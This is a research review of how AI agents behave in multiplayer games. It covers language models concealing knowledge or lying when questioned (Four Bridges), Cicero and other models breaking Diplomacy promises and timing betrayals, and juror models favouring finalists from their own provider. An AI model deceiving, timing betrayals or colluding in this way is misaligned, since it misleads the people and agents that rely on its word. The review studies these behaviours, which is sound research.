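The opponents may also have been easy to deceive. Reference agents closed a deal in 94.0% of their negotiations and accepted 67.6% of those deals without a counteroffer. Humans who played against the models accepted only 56.3% of their deals that way. They also closed deals less often, though the paper gives their rate as 73.5% in its introduction and detailed results table and 83.5% in its main results section. The lower figure is probably correct because it appears twice, once with a margin of error. Deception might therefore bring fewer wins against people.

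These results concern hidden intentions and lies rather than hidden strength. The game conceals distant armies from everyone, so a strong player doesn't have to hide them. The researchers didn't measure whether players kept their visible armies small to avoid attention.

### Hidden knowledge in Four Bridges

An agent can conceal information without lying. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language-model agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is a "death room". An agent scores 2 points if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other agent, and 0 if the room is more crowded. It loses a point in the death room. One agent knows which room is deadly. The agents can talk for 35 seconds before they start choosing.

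The informed agent's prompt described its knowledge as secret and asked it to maximise its score, but nobody instructed it to deceive. Eight models each played this role 49 times. The informed agent was deceptive in 73% of games, under a broad definition that includes staying silent when others need the information. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

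Outright lies were very rare. A false statement about a room's safety or the informed agent's own knowledge was that agent's main form of deception in only one of the 392 games. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually suggested that another agent take the deadly room, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone there.

That changed when the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of them, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Casey and colleagues suggest that the other agents' questions caused both changes. An agent can hide information by staying silent while nobody suspects it has any, but a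 direct question pushes it towards either telling the truth or lying.

The concealment depended on what others knew, which suggests that it was at least partly strategic. The stakes for the other agents mattered much less. When the informed agent learned that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, from 100% to 76%.

Concealment brought little benefit in the original game. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of games, and whether it behaved honestly or deceptively made little difference. One reason is that the other agents often doubted honest warnings. Even when the informed agent openly identified the death room, at least one agent entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% when it did not.

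Honesty was a greater disadvantage in a separate experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity enough to eliminate deception, it had a food room to itself in 27% of games, down from 80%. The other agents in that experiment were more trusting and responded faster, so they could act on a warning before the informed agent had secured a room.

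The advantage the informed agent hides is its knowledge. Its rivals can't attack it for being ahead, so the game doesn't test whether a strong agent tries to look weak.

### Hidden money in Cattle Trade

A bluff usually makes a player look stronger than it is, which is the opposite of threat concealment. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) tested seven inexpensive language models in a four-player card game with hidden money. Players collect sets of four matching animals. If two players own the same kind of animal, one can challenge the other for it by offering money cards face down. Some money cards are worth zero. The other player either accepts the hidden offer and gives up the animal, or makes a hidden counteroffer, and the higher offer wins. An offer of only zeros is a pure bluff, and any counteroffer with real money beats it.

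Frequent bluffing was not associated with strong play among the models. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, bluffed in 8.8% of its offers, while the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, bluffed in 25.7%. But TrackerAgent, a simple program that was one of the strongest players overall, bluffed in 27.0%. The choice of target may matter more than the frequency of bluffing. Gemini 3 Flash made zero-value offers against opponents who had run out of money and large offers to those who could afford to compete.

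Because players' money was hidden, a rich player could also pretend to be poor. Müller and Müller didn't measure this, but their results suggest that the pretence would be hard to keep up. TrackerAgent estimated each opponent's wealth from public events and adjusted its bids to match. It ranked above six of the seven language models. Some models also bid more than they had, which under the rules revealed their money to everyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did this in 1.2% of auctions.

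The models ran with limited reasoning, so stronger ones might handle hidden money better. But concealment works only if rivals fail to piece together the public evidence, and even a simple program can piece together some of it.

### How well language models keep secrets

Language models have often been poor at keeping secrets when they couldn't stay silent. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) used The Chameleon, a word game with four players and a list of 16 words. Every player except the chameleon knows which word is secret. Each player says one related word, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the players pick the wrong person, or if it is caught but guesses the secret word.

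The informed players therefore have to prove to each other that they know the word without giving it away. When GPT-5 played every role, the informed players caught the chameleon in 64 of 100 games but won none, because the chameleon always guessed the word. They could have won about 23% of games by giving uninformative answers and always voting for the first player, who is the chameleon a quarter of the time, since a blind guess at the word fails 15 times out of 16. In a test with GPT-4.1, the chameleon could guess the word about 85% of the time from the first informed player's answer alone.

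Telling models to be more secretive helped only a little. When told to be cryptic, Llama 3.1 70B's informed players won 7% of their games instead of 6%. The researchers then directly altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with revealing less, and the win rate rose to 11%. After getting caught, the chameleon guessed correctly 48% of the time, down from 86%. Karabag and colleagues conclude that models have some ability to conceal information but normally don't use that ability.

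*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) found a similar weakness in models playing Secret Hitler, where a minority team must hide its identity from the majority. Models on the minority team often revealed hidden information and failed to keep up their deception, and their games were about 40% shorter than those between humans. Prompting the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory didn't improve their play.

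Both studies used models that are now old, including Llama 3.1 70B, so newer models may keep secrets better. Their games also differ from Four Bridges, where an agent could often protect its secret by saying nothing. Informed players in The Chameleon had to reveal part of what they knew. A leader in a free-for-all game faces a problem closer to theirs, because it must tell its allies enough to cooperate without revealing how far ahead it is.

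### Which results show hidden strength

Most of these experiments involve hidden intentions, knowledge or identity, and only the poker games clearly involve hidden strength.

| Agent or game | What players hide | How they hide it | Hidden strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Strong and weak hands | Balanced betting | Yes, to win chips |
| Solly | Strong and weak digits | Bids and rebids | Sometimes, to win units |
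| Cooperate to Compete | Objectives and plans | Lies and omissions | Not measured |
| Four Bridges | Which room is deadly | Silence, suggestions and some lies | No, knowledge |
| Cattle Trade | The low value of an offer | Face-down bluffs | No, the reverse |
| The Chameleon | The secret word, or ignorance of it | Vague answers | No, knowledge |
| Secret Hitler | Team membership | Lies and misleading votes | No, identity |

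None of these results shows an agent playing down its strength because it fears several rivals. To test for this, a game would need to let players see and disguise strength, and give them a reason to attack whoever seems strongest. Poker gives players no such reason, and *Cooperate to Compete* hides distant armies automatically. Murphy's elimination game comes closer, since its players have good reason to vote out a strong rival, but we can't tell from GPT-5.5's wins whether it was hiding its strength or the others failed to notice it.

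## Waiting before attacking or breaking an alliance

A player that hides hostile intentions still has to decide when to act on them. If it attacks too early, the target may be ready or have allies free to help, but if it waits too long, another player may strike first. Delayed aggression means postponing an attack or betrayal until it is more likely to succeed.

Waiting to attack or break an alliance counts as strategic restraint only if the player waits because of how it expects other players to react. For example, a Risk player who could take a neighbour's territory now might wait until the neighbour's ally is busy elsewhere, giving up an immediate gain to avoid the ally's response. Waiting only for reinforcements does not count, because the player would wait just as long if nobody were going to react.

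### Other reasons for a late attack

On the board, a betrayal on the tenth turn looks the same whether the player planned it from the first turn or thought of it a moment earlier. Delayed aggression is only one of several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Could the player have attacked earlier? | Why it attacks now |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed aggression | Yes | The attack has become likely enough to succeed |
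| Change of mind | Yes | It meant to keep the peace but now prefers to attack |
| Retaliation | Yes | The target did something hostile |
| Late opportunity | No | The attack has only just become possible |

A change of mind is the hardest explanation to rule out because it can have the same trigger as delayed aggression. An unguarded border may tempt a sincere ally as well as one that planned to attack all along. The best evidence is therefore a record of the player's plans from before the attack, such as private notes.

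The explanations can also overlap. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' games, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue for a betrayal and turned on Blue only after using its support. Yellow's behavior looks like both retaliation and delayed aggression.

### When to stop waiting

Whether waiting pays depends on how fast the odds improve and how dangerous it is to wait. Let w(t) be the chance that an attack at step t succeeds, and let h be the chance that a rival attacks first, before the next step, and ruins the plan. If the agent waits one step and then attacks, it succeeds with probability (1 − h)·w(t + 1). It should therefore wait as long as

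(1 − h)·w(t + 1) > w(t)

Suppose h is 0.1 and the chance of success rises from 0.30 to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.53 over four steps.

| Step | Chance of success if it attacks now | Chance if it waits one more step | Better choice | Chance of success with this timing, as seen from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.378 | Wait | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.450 | Wait | 0.378 |
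| 3 | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.477 | Attack | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.386 |

The agent waits twice and attacks at the third step. With h at 0.1, waiting another step is justified only if it raises the chance of success by more than 11% of its current value. The first wait raises it by 40% and the second by 19%, but a third would raise it by only 6%.

The same agent would attack immediately if h were 0.3, since 0.7 × 0.42 is only 0.294. So an agent may attack early because it is in more danger than one that waits, not because it is more aggressive.

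Looking one step ahead is enough here because the improvements keep shrinking. If the chance of success jumped to 0.70 at a fifth step, the agent should wait for it, because at the third step that later attack is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.567. In general, the agent should compare attacking now with the best later attack.

### Deadlines, extra rivals and reputation

If an agent knows when the game will end, it has to attack before then, even if its odds are still improving. Attacking near the end also leaves others no time to punish it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes an example among its more than 80 test scenarios for learning agents. The agent under test joins seven others in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. The seven cooperate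 until partners have cheated them twice, and then try to cheat everyone for the rest of the game. Because every game lasts 1,000 steps, the designers think the best strategy is probably to cooperate until near the end and then cheat, when it is too late for the others to retaliate.

Rivals can make the same calculation, so the danger that one of them strikes first may grow as the end approaches. If h rose to 0.2 after the second step, waiting for the third would be worth only 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, and the agent would attack at the second step. Rivals who expect this have a reason to strike even earlier, just as a fixed last round undermines peace in a truel.

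Extra rivals can also lead the agent to attack sooner. If each rival independently attacks the agent with probability 0.1 per step, the chance that none attacks in a given step is 0.81 with two rivals and 0.66 with four. With the same chances of success as before, the agent would attack at the second step against two rivals and at the first step against four.

But rivals may attack each other instead. If each player attacks with probability 0.1 per step and picks its target at random, each player's chance of being attacked in a step stays close to 0.1, however many players there are. Fighting among rivals may also weaken future targets, in which case extra rivals are a reason to wait longer.

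An agent tends to delay betrayal when its reputation carries over to later games. Suppose an agent that attacks, successfully or not, loses the equivalent of 0.3 of a win in later games. At the third step, attacking is now worth 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, while waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.53 − 0.30) = 0.207, so the agent waits one step longer. If the loss were above 0.53, none of these attacks would be worthwhile.

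### So Long Sucker

In some games, a player almost always needs an alliance to win, but must also end it to win. The mathematicians Mel Hausner, John Nash and Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik designed So Long Sucker this way in 1950. The paper *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) explains the rules and analyses the end of the game.

Four players each start with chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player puts a chip on a pile and usually chooses who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the owner of that colour captures the pile, discards at least one of its chips and keeps the rest. A player with no chips on its turn is out unless another player donates one. The last player left wins.

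Players often need a deal to be sure of a capture. In one example, Yellow is low on chips, and Red promises Yellow a chip from a pile in return for the turn. Red can then capture the pile, but the rules don't force Red to hand over the promised chip. De Carufel and Jerade note that betrayal may work better in a single game, while people who play together repeatedly need a reputation for keeping their word.

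Once only two players remain, one of them can always force a win. Suppose that Blue is about to move and only blue and red chips are in play. Every pile has at most one chip, except perhaps one longer pile with a red chip on top. De Carufel and Jerade prove that Blue can force a win exactly when

Blue's number of blue chips > Red's number of red chips

Chips of the opponent's colour don't count, so a player with many of them can still be in a losing position. If the two numbers are equal, Blue loses because it has to move first. If the board also has a longer pile with a blue chip on top, Blue can capture it immediately, as long as it holds a blue chip. The blue chips in that pile then count towards Blue's total.

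This result suggests when a player should break an alliance of two against one. Suppose Blue has four blue chips, Red has two red ones, and they are about to eliminate the third player. If nothing else changes, Blue will win the duel that follows, so it can safely keep its promises until then. Red needs to improve its position or switch sides while the third player is still there to help. However, the theorem doesn't cover the three-player stage, and leftover chips of other colours would complicate the count.

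Learning agents have not yet shown this kind of timing. In *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan and Adak (2024) trained three types of agent through 10,000 games of self-play. They removed negotiation to make the game manageable, so the agents had no explicit deals to break. The agents averaged 102 to 108 points out of a maximum of about 200, compared with −9 for random play.

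Those points are weak evidence about strategy. Sharan and Adak's payoff table gives points only to the winner, but their formula for each move's reward depends only on whether the move is legal and how late in the game it comes. An illegal move loses 5 points and a legal one gains up to 5. The agents mostly had to learn the rules, and they still made occasional illegal moves. Sharan and Adak conclude that the agents often acted "reactively rather than strategically".

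### Letting others fight first

In Territory: Rooms, another game in the Melting Pot collection, a player can also wait for its rivals to eliminate each other. Nine agents start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming resources, which also serve as walls. After 100 steps, a claimed resource has a 1% chance of rewarding its owner at each step.

Every agent also has a weapon. A hit removes another agent for the rest of the game and frees everything that agent had claimed. Two hits on a resource destroy it permanently.

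An agent that waits to claim a resource has less time to collect rewards from it. If it claims the resource at the start of the 1,000 steps and keeps it, it will receive about nine rewards on average, compared with about four if it claims the resource halfway through. But invading early is also risky, because an agent that leaves its room gives its neighbours a chance to take the room.

In one scenario, the agent under test has eight aggressive neighbours that are likely to fight each other. Leibo and colleagues judge that its best strategy is often to "invade after a battle", when it can claim the areas eliminated agents left behind.

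This claim is about the game, not what agents learned. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with several algorithms and reported the average reward in each scenario, which doesn't show when an agent invaded. Their agents had also never met these neighbours in training, so they could only have learned to wait from games against one another.

The best time to attack may depend on the opponents and the map. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a later version of the collection, includes an open map without rooms, where an agent that removes all its potential competitors at the start can reasonably claim every resource. The same basic rules can therefore reward an immediate attack.

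### Cicero's broken agreements

Cicero is a common example in arguments about planned betrayal by AI agents. Meta built it in 2022 to play full-press Diplomacy with people, combining a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planning program. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

Cicero's designers tried to make it honest by training it on a "truthful" subset of human games and having its language model write each message to fit the moves its planning program had chosen. They described it as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

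These measures make a false promise about the current turn less likely, but they don't prevent a later betrayal. A program that makes new plans each turn can promise peace in spring, with no attack planned, and still attack in autumn. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Cicero also filtered its messages in a way that concealed hostile plans. It could therefore hide a planned attack without saying anything false.

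Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found several broken agreements in transcripts of Cicero's games. In the most serious case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the betrayal with Germany. The order of the messages supports their argument but doesn't quite settle the matter, since Cicero's plan could have switched to defending England and then back. A log of the moves Cicero was planning when it wrote to England would show which explanation is right.

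The other cases are weaker evidence of planning. Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. It may have changed its mind after making the agreement. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. If that was the real reason, Cicero attacked because waiting had become dangerous, as it should under the stopping rule when h is high. But it gave this explanation only after attacking, so it may have been an excuse.

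*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* agrees that Cicero was deceptive, based on what Cicero led other players to believe, but adds that its designers neither wanted nor anticipated this. The paper attributes the deception to Cicero pursuing goals in a game that penalises players for revealing hostile plans.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word, which can't be judged from selected transcripts. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew they were facing a computer program. The researchers extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the orders that followed.

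| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. However, only about half of the breaches that the automatic detector flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It also checked only specific moves, so it would miss a player who promised a general alliance and then attacked. The results still fit with those of Park and colleagues. Cicero sometimes deceived people, but probably no more often than people deceived each other.

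The human players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their suspicions were unreliable, because they recognised only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

People also lied more to Cicero than to one another. Lies made up about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and about 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report lower rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. They suggest that people lied more freely to Cicero because they believed it doesn't hold grudges, which fits the idea that fear for one's reputation discourages betrayal.

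Cicero seems to have won mainly through tactics, so its success isn't evidence of well-timed betrayals either. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Players only as strong as their opponents would have won about 14 from the same seats. But in 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres to a player's total, which could easily be chance. By comparison, playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8.

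### Broken promises between language models

The general-purpose language models in the Diplomacy study by Duffy and colleagues had no separate planning program. The table shows what share of each type of promise each model broke.

| Model | Joint attack | Support for another player's units | Defence | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 62.3% | 74.4% | 34.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.8% | 65.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
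| Kimi-K2 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 78.1% | 76.0% | 28.7% | 23.2% |

"Defence" includes promises not to attack. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises overall, at 51%. Nearly half of its promises were to attack jointly, but this explains little of the difference, because Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini.

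Duffy and colleagues used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges. The first read the messages that each model sent as France, identified promises, sorted them by type and rated its own confidence. When it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it rated most confidently. The second judge compared that promise with France's next set of orders. It counted the promise as broken if France attacked directly, helped another player attack or failed to provide help it had promised.

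To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three levels of randomness. The judgements agreed 84% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since the kappa score was 0.5, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The test also compared GPT-4o only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the judgements were right.

Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that models understand the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise. On this view, models keep promises that do little to disadvantage them and break those that would limit their freedom.

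Difficulty may also explain much of it, since support requires a precise order and neutrality may require none. The standard prompt listed the ways a model's units could support each other but not the ways they could support another country's units, so the models had to work those out themselves.

The breach rates also don't show whether the models planned to break their promises from the start. The second judge could label a breach as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or a response to pressure, but these labels were guesses about motive because its prompt contained only the promises and the later actions.

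The private summary that each model wrote after negotiating is better evidence. In it, each model had to state its intended moves, including those it had agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". If a model wrote that it wouldn't keep a promise, it had decided to break it before writing its orders. If it wrote that it would keep the promise but its orders broke it, it more likely changed its mind late or made a mistake. The published breach rates don't separate these cases.

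The breach rates also don't measure delay, because the judge checked only the next orders. Suppose a model renewed a promise of peace every turn while it prepared an attack, then invaded on the eleventh turn. The judge would count ten kept promises and one broken one, although the whole sequence was a betrayal. Duffy and colleagues say "sophisticated betrayal timing" emerged without special training, but the breach rates can't support that claim.

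The game in which Kimi-K2 invaded a compliant Italy comes closer. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. It offered to move one of its own armies to Tuscany, next to Rome, and to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. In spring 1908, three rounds of moves later, France invaded. In its private diary, Kimi-K2 noted that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and could move on to Rome.

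Retaliation is an unlikely explanation, since Italy had done what France demanded. The army's position also made the invasion easier than it would have been in 1906. But the diary entry is about the invasion and doesn't show what Kimi-K2 intended when it made the offer. It may have planned the attack from the beginning, or it may have noticed only later that the agreement had left its army in a good position to invade.

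## Losing players who decide the winner

A player with no chance of winning may still have enough power to decide which rival wins, and using that power is called kingmaking. A player who betrays an ally usually hopes the ally will no longer matter, but the ally may still be able to do this. In Diplomacy, for example, Kimi-K2 offered information to its conqueror, which would have been kingmaking if the offer had decided the game.

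A kingmaker can no longer win, so its own choices aren't strategic restraint. But it can cause restraint in others, because a player who expects the losers to choose the winner has a reason not to make enemies.

Three other behaviours can look similar:

| Behaviour | Can the player still win? | Why it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Kingmaking | No | Its own chance of winning gives it no reason to prefer either rival |
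| Leader-targeting | Usually | It hopes to win once the leader is stopped |
| Collusion | Usually | It has agreed to work with a partner, and both expect to gain |
| Spite | Either way | It wants to hurt another player, even at a cost to itself |

A beaten player who decides the winner out of dislike for the other candidate is both a kingmaker and spiteful. Spite is hard to identify in a contest because hurting a rival can also improve a player's own standing. In a two-player bargaining game, He and colleagues found that GPT-4o rejected 78% of offers that gave it less than half the tokens, while GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of such offers. With each rejection, GPT-4o gave up tokens but denied its opponent a larger gain. Since the player with more tokens won, the rejections may have been ordinary competition rather than spite.

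### Three gladiators

Suppose three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. On its turn, a gladiator must fight one of the others. The weaker one dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the weaker one had. The last one alive wins.

| First fight | Survivor of that fight | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 4 | The 4, with 1 strength left | The 5 |
| 3 against 5 | The 5, with 2 strength left | The 4 |
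| 4 against 5 | The 5, with 1 strength left | The 3 |

The gladiator that stays out of the first fight wins, because the survivor of that fight has at most 2 strength left. The gladiator that moves first has to fight, so it can't win, but it chooses which of the other two does. Even the strongest gladiator, if it moves first, can only choose between fighting the gladiator with strength 3, which lets the one with strength 4 win, and fighting the one with strength 4, which lets the one with strength 3 win.

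A prize for second place can remove the incentive to attack a leader, but it helps less when losing players decide the winner. If the 4 moves first, it will fight the 3, because it survives that fight and finishes second. But the 3 dies in its first fight whichever opponent it picks, and the 5 finishes second either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one opponent over the other.

### Why self-interest gives no answer

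*Three-player impartial games* (Propp, 1998) gives an even smaller example, a game of Nim with one heap of one counter and another of two. Three players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

| First player's move | What is left | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Take the single counter | One heap of two | Second player, by taking both |
| Take both counters from the larger heap | One counter | Second player |
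| Take one counter from the larger heap | Two heaps of one | Third player |

The first player loses whichever move it makes. If it chose among its three moves at random, the second player would win two-thirds of the time. A program that always took the first move on its list would favour the same opponent in every game. An observer could mistake either pattern for a preference between opponents.

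In *Player preferences in N-player games* (2018), Edixhoven and Kosters tried to simplify three-player games while assuming as little as possible about the players. Their selfish player prefers a certain win to a possible win, and a possible win to a certain loss. These preferences give player 1 no basis for choosing whether player 2 or player 3 wins. They then made the players more prudent, so that they also avoid options that could lead to worse positions, and proved that player 1 still has no basis for that choice.

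Predicting the choice therefore takes an extra assumption. Propp describes one by Bob Li, who ranks all the players by how recently they moved when the game ended. Under this ranking, the first player in the Nim example would let the second player win in order to finish second instead of last. Philip Straffin's "McCarthy's revenge rule" instead specifies how a beaten player chooses between its opponents. Propp objects that a winning strategy built on such assumptions is reliable only against opponents who can see all the way to the end of the game.

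Game-playing programs have the same problem. In the three-player tic-tac-toe of *ColosseumRL* (2019), a set of games for training agents, the winner gets 1 and both losers get −1. Once a player is certain to lose, it gets −1 whatever it does, so MaxN search has no basis for choosing its move. Its rivals can't predict that move from its payoffs either, even though the move may decide which of them wins.

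Reinforcement learning can't teach a losing agent to prefer one move when every move earns the same reward. The agent's choice must come from something else, such as a tie-breaking rule, a habit it learned in positions where it could still win, or the human games and writing it was trained on. A language model's choice might reflect loyalty to an ally or resentment of a betrayal. Kingmaking can therefore reveal dispositions that are hidden while an agent is trying to win.

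There are two exceptions. An agent that wrongly believes it can still win may be trying to win, and one that will meet the same rivals again may gain from rewarding its friends. Rivals also have a practical reason to learn an agent's dispositions. Sturtevant and Bowling argue in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* that modelling opponents is necessary for good play in games with more than two players.

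A losing player can also have a selfish reason to act if the game allows a draw, as Diplomacy does. Suppose two players could each win, and a third can't win but can stop either of them. If the third player prefers a draw to a loss, it can threaten to help one rival win unless the other accepts a draw. The threat is credible because, once a draw is no longer possible, the third player loses whether or not it carries out the threat. A beaten player's threat to take revenge on a traitor is credible for the same reason. By contrast, the Sanctioning Agents that Kramár and colleagues tested in Diplomacy reduced their own chance of winning to punish a broken promise.

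### A free choice in three-player poker

A poker player can have similar power without being beaten. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a set of equilibria in which player 2 can shift winnings from player 1 to player 3 without reducing its own. In the two-player game, each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium.

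The three-player game has the same rules, but with four cards, numbered 1 to 4. In these equilibria, player 1 always checks at first. Player 2 then chooses how often to bet with a weak card, a probability called β that can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4. The players' average results per hand, in chips, are:

| Player | Formula | If β = 0 | If β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −(1/2 + β)/24 | −1/48 (−0.021) | −1/32 (−0.031) |
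| Player 2 | −(1/2)/24 | −1/48 (−0.021) | −1/48 (−0.021) |
| Player 3 | (1 + β)/24 | 1/24 (0.042) | 5/96 (0.052) |

Player 2 can thus move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand. That is small, but it increases player 1's average loss by half, and player 1 can't prevent it by changing its own strategy.

In one equilibrium, for example, player 2 bets a 2 with probability β and a 4 with probability 2β, and never bets a 1 or a 3. There are 24 possible deals, and player 2 holds each card in six of them. For each card, the next table shows how many more chips each player wins on average if player 2 bets instead of checking, summed over those six deals.

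| Player 2's card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With the 4, player 2 collects the same amount on average by betting or checking, but from a different opponent. If player 2 bets, player 1 sometimes calls with a 3 and loses an extra chip. If player 2 checks, player 3 sometimes bluffs with a 2 and loses an extra chip.

Because player 2 bets its 4s twice as often as its 2s, the second row of the table counts twice. Over all 24 deals, player 1 loses 2β − β = β, and player 3 gains the same amount. Player 2 can't just bet its 4s and skip the bluffs, because player 1 would then stop calling with a 3.

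This isn't strictly kingmaking, since player 2 isn't beaten and poker has no single winner. But player 2 again has no reason to prefer either choice based on its own winnings. Szafron and colleagues note that an earlier poker book constructed an artificial example of the same effect, whereas nobody designed Kuhn poker to produce it. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the effect in an even smaller game when the pot is large enough, and suggests that it could matter in repeated play. For example, player 3 might collude with player 2 by paying for its favour.

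A player can lose chips by doing the favour. Szafron and colleagues give an example in which the players follow strategies from different equilibria. Player 3 still gains the extra 1/96 of a chip, but it comes from player 2 instead of player 1.

### Votes by eliminated players in Agent Island

In elimination games, players who have already lost choose the winner, so kingmaking is part of the rules. Murphy's *Agent Island* provides the most data, with 999 games among 49 language models. The two finalists each make a last speech, and then the five eliminated players vote privately and explain their choice.

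Murphy investigated whether these jurors favoured finalists from their own provider, the company that made the model. The analysis covered only finals between models from different providers. It treated each pairing of a juror with a finalist as one observation, which gave 3,601 in total, and fitted this equation:

vote = popularity of the finalist's provider + β × same provider + error

"Vote" is 1 if the juror chose that finalist and 0 otherwise, and "same provider" is 1 if the juror and finalist came from the same company. The popularity term matters because some companies' finalists did better regardless of the juror's company. Jurors from other companies backed OpenAI's finalists about 61% of the time, compared with 41% for Google's and xAI's.

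After this adjustment, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 11.8 points. A second version of the equation estimated the effect for each provider:

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from same-provider jurors (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
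| xAI | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others | 3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

The effect is statistically significant only for OpenAI. Google's and xAI's models may show it too, since their intervals are wide enough to include an effect as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic's interval excludes an effect that large, so its models probably show less of this preference than OpenAI's.

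A preference of this size can change who wins. If the other four jurors each choose a finalist at random, they split evenly 3/8 of the time, and the fifth juror then decides the game. A 15.7-point advantage with that juror would raise a finalist's chance of winning by about 6 points.

This also complicates the models' ranking, because Murphy's scoring method assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. OpenAI supplied 11 of the 49 models, more than any other company, and took the top four places. Its finalists may often have had sympathetic jurors. But they were also the most popular with jurors from other companies, so favouritism can't fully explain their success.

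### Explanations other than loyalty

Jurors could only be loyal to a provider if they recognised a related model behind an anonymous label. They might recognise it by its writing style, but there are simpler explanations.

Models from the same company probably have similar training, so they may write alike and value the same qualities in a speech. A juror could prefer a finalist from its own company without knowing who made it. In one game Murphy published, several players used nearly the same vocabulary, praising "auditable" behaviour and "falsifiable" standards. A player labelled QSZX noticed the similar wording in two rivals' speeches and called it "coordination pretending to be principle". The others voted QSZX out, and the two rivals reached the final. Murphy doesn't identify the models in that game, so we can't tell whether the two rivals came from the same company.

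Jurors may also have been rewarding former allies. If similar models form alliances more easily early in the game, a juror could have voted for a related finalist because the two had been allies.

Differences in skill could produce the same pattern. When one OpenAI model is on the jury and another is in the final, the finalist has outlasted a related model, so it is more likely to be one of OpenAI's stronger models, which would win more votes from all jurors. OpenAI's models ranged from first place to 47th, but Murphy's equation adjusts only for each company's average popularity. Comparing how related and unrelated jurors voted on the same finalist in the same game would remove this problem.

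Murphy also warns that the models had little at stake, since they received no explicit reward for winning. They may choose differently when the outcome matters to them or to the people they work for.

### Whether jurors punish betrayal

The *Elimination Game Benchmark* by lechmazur also ends with a vote by the eliminated players. Before each elimination, players make public statements and then pair off for private talks.

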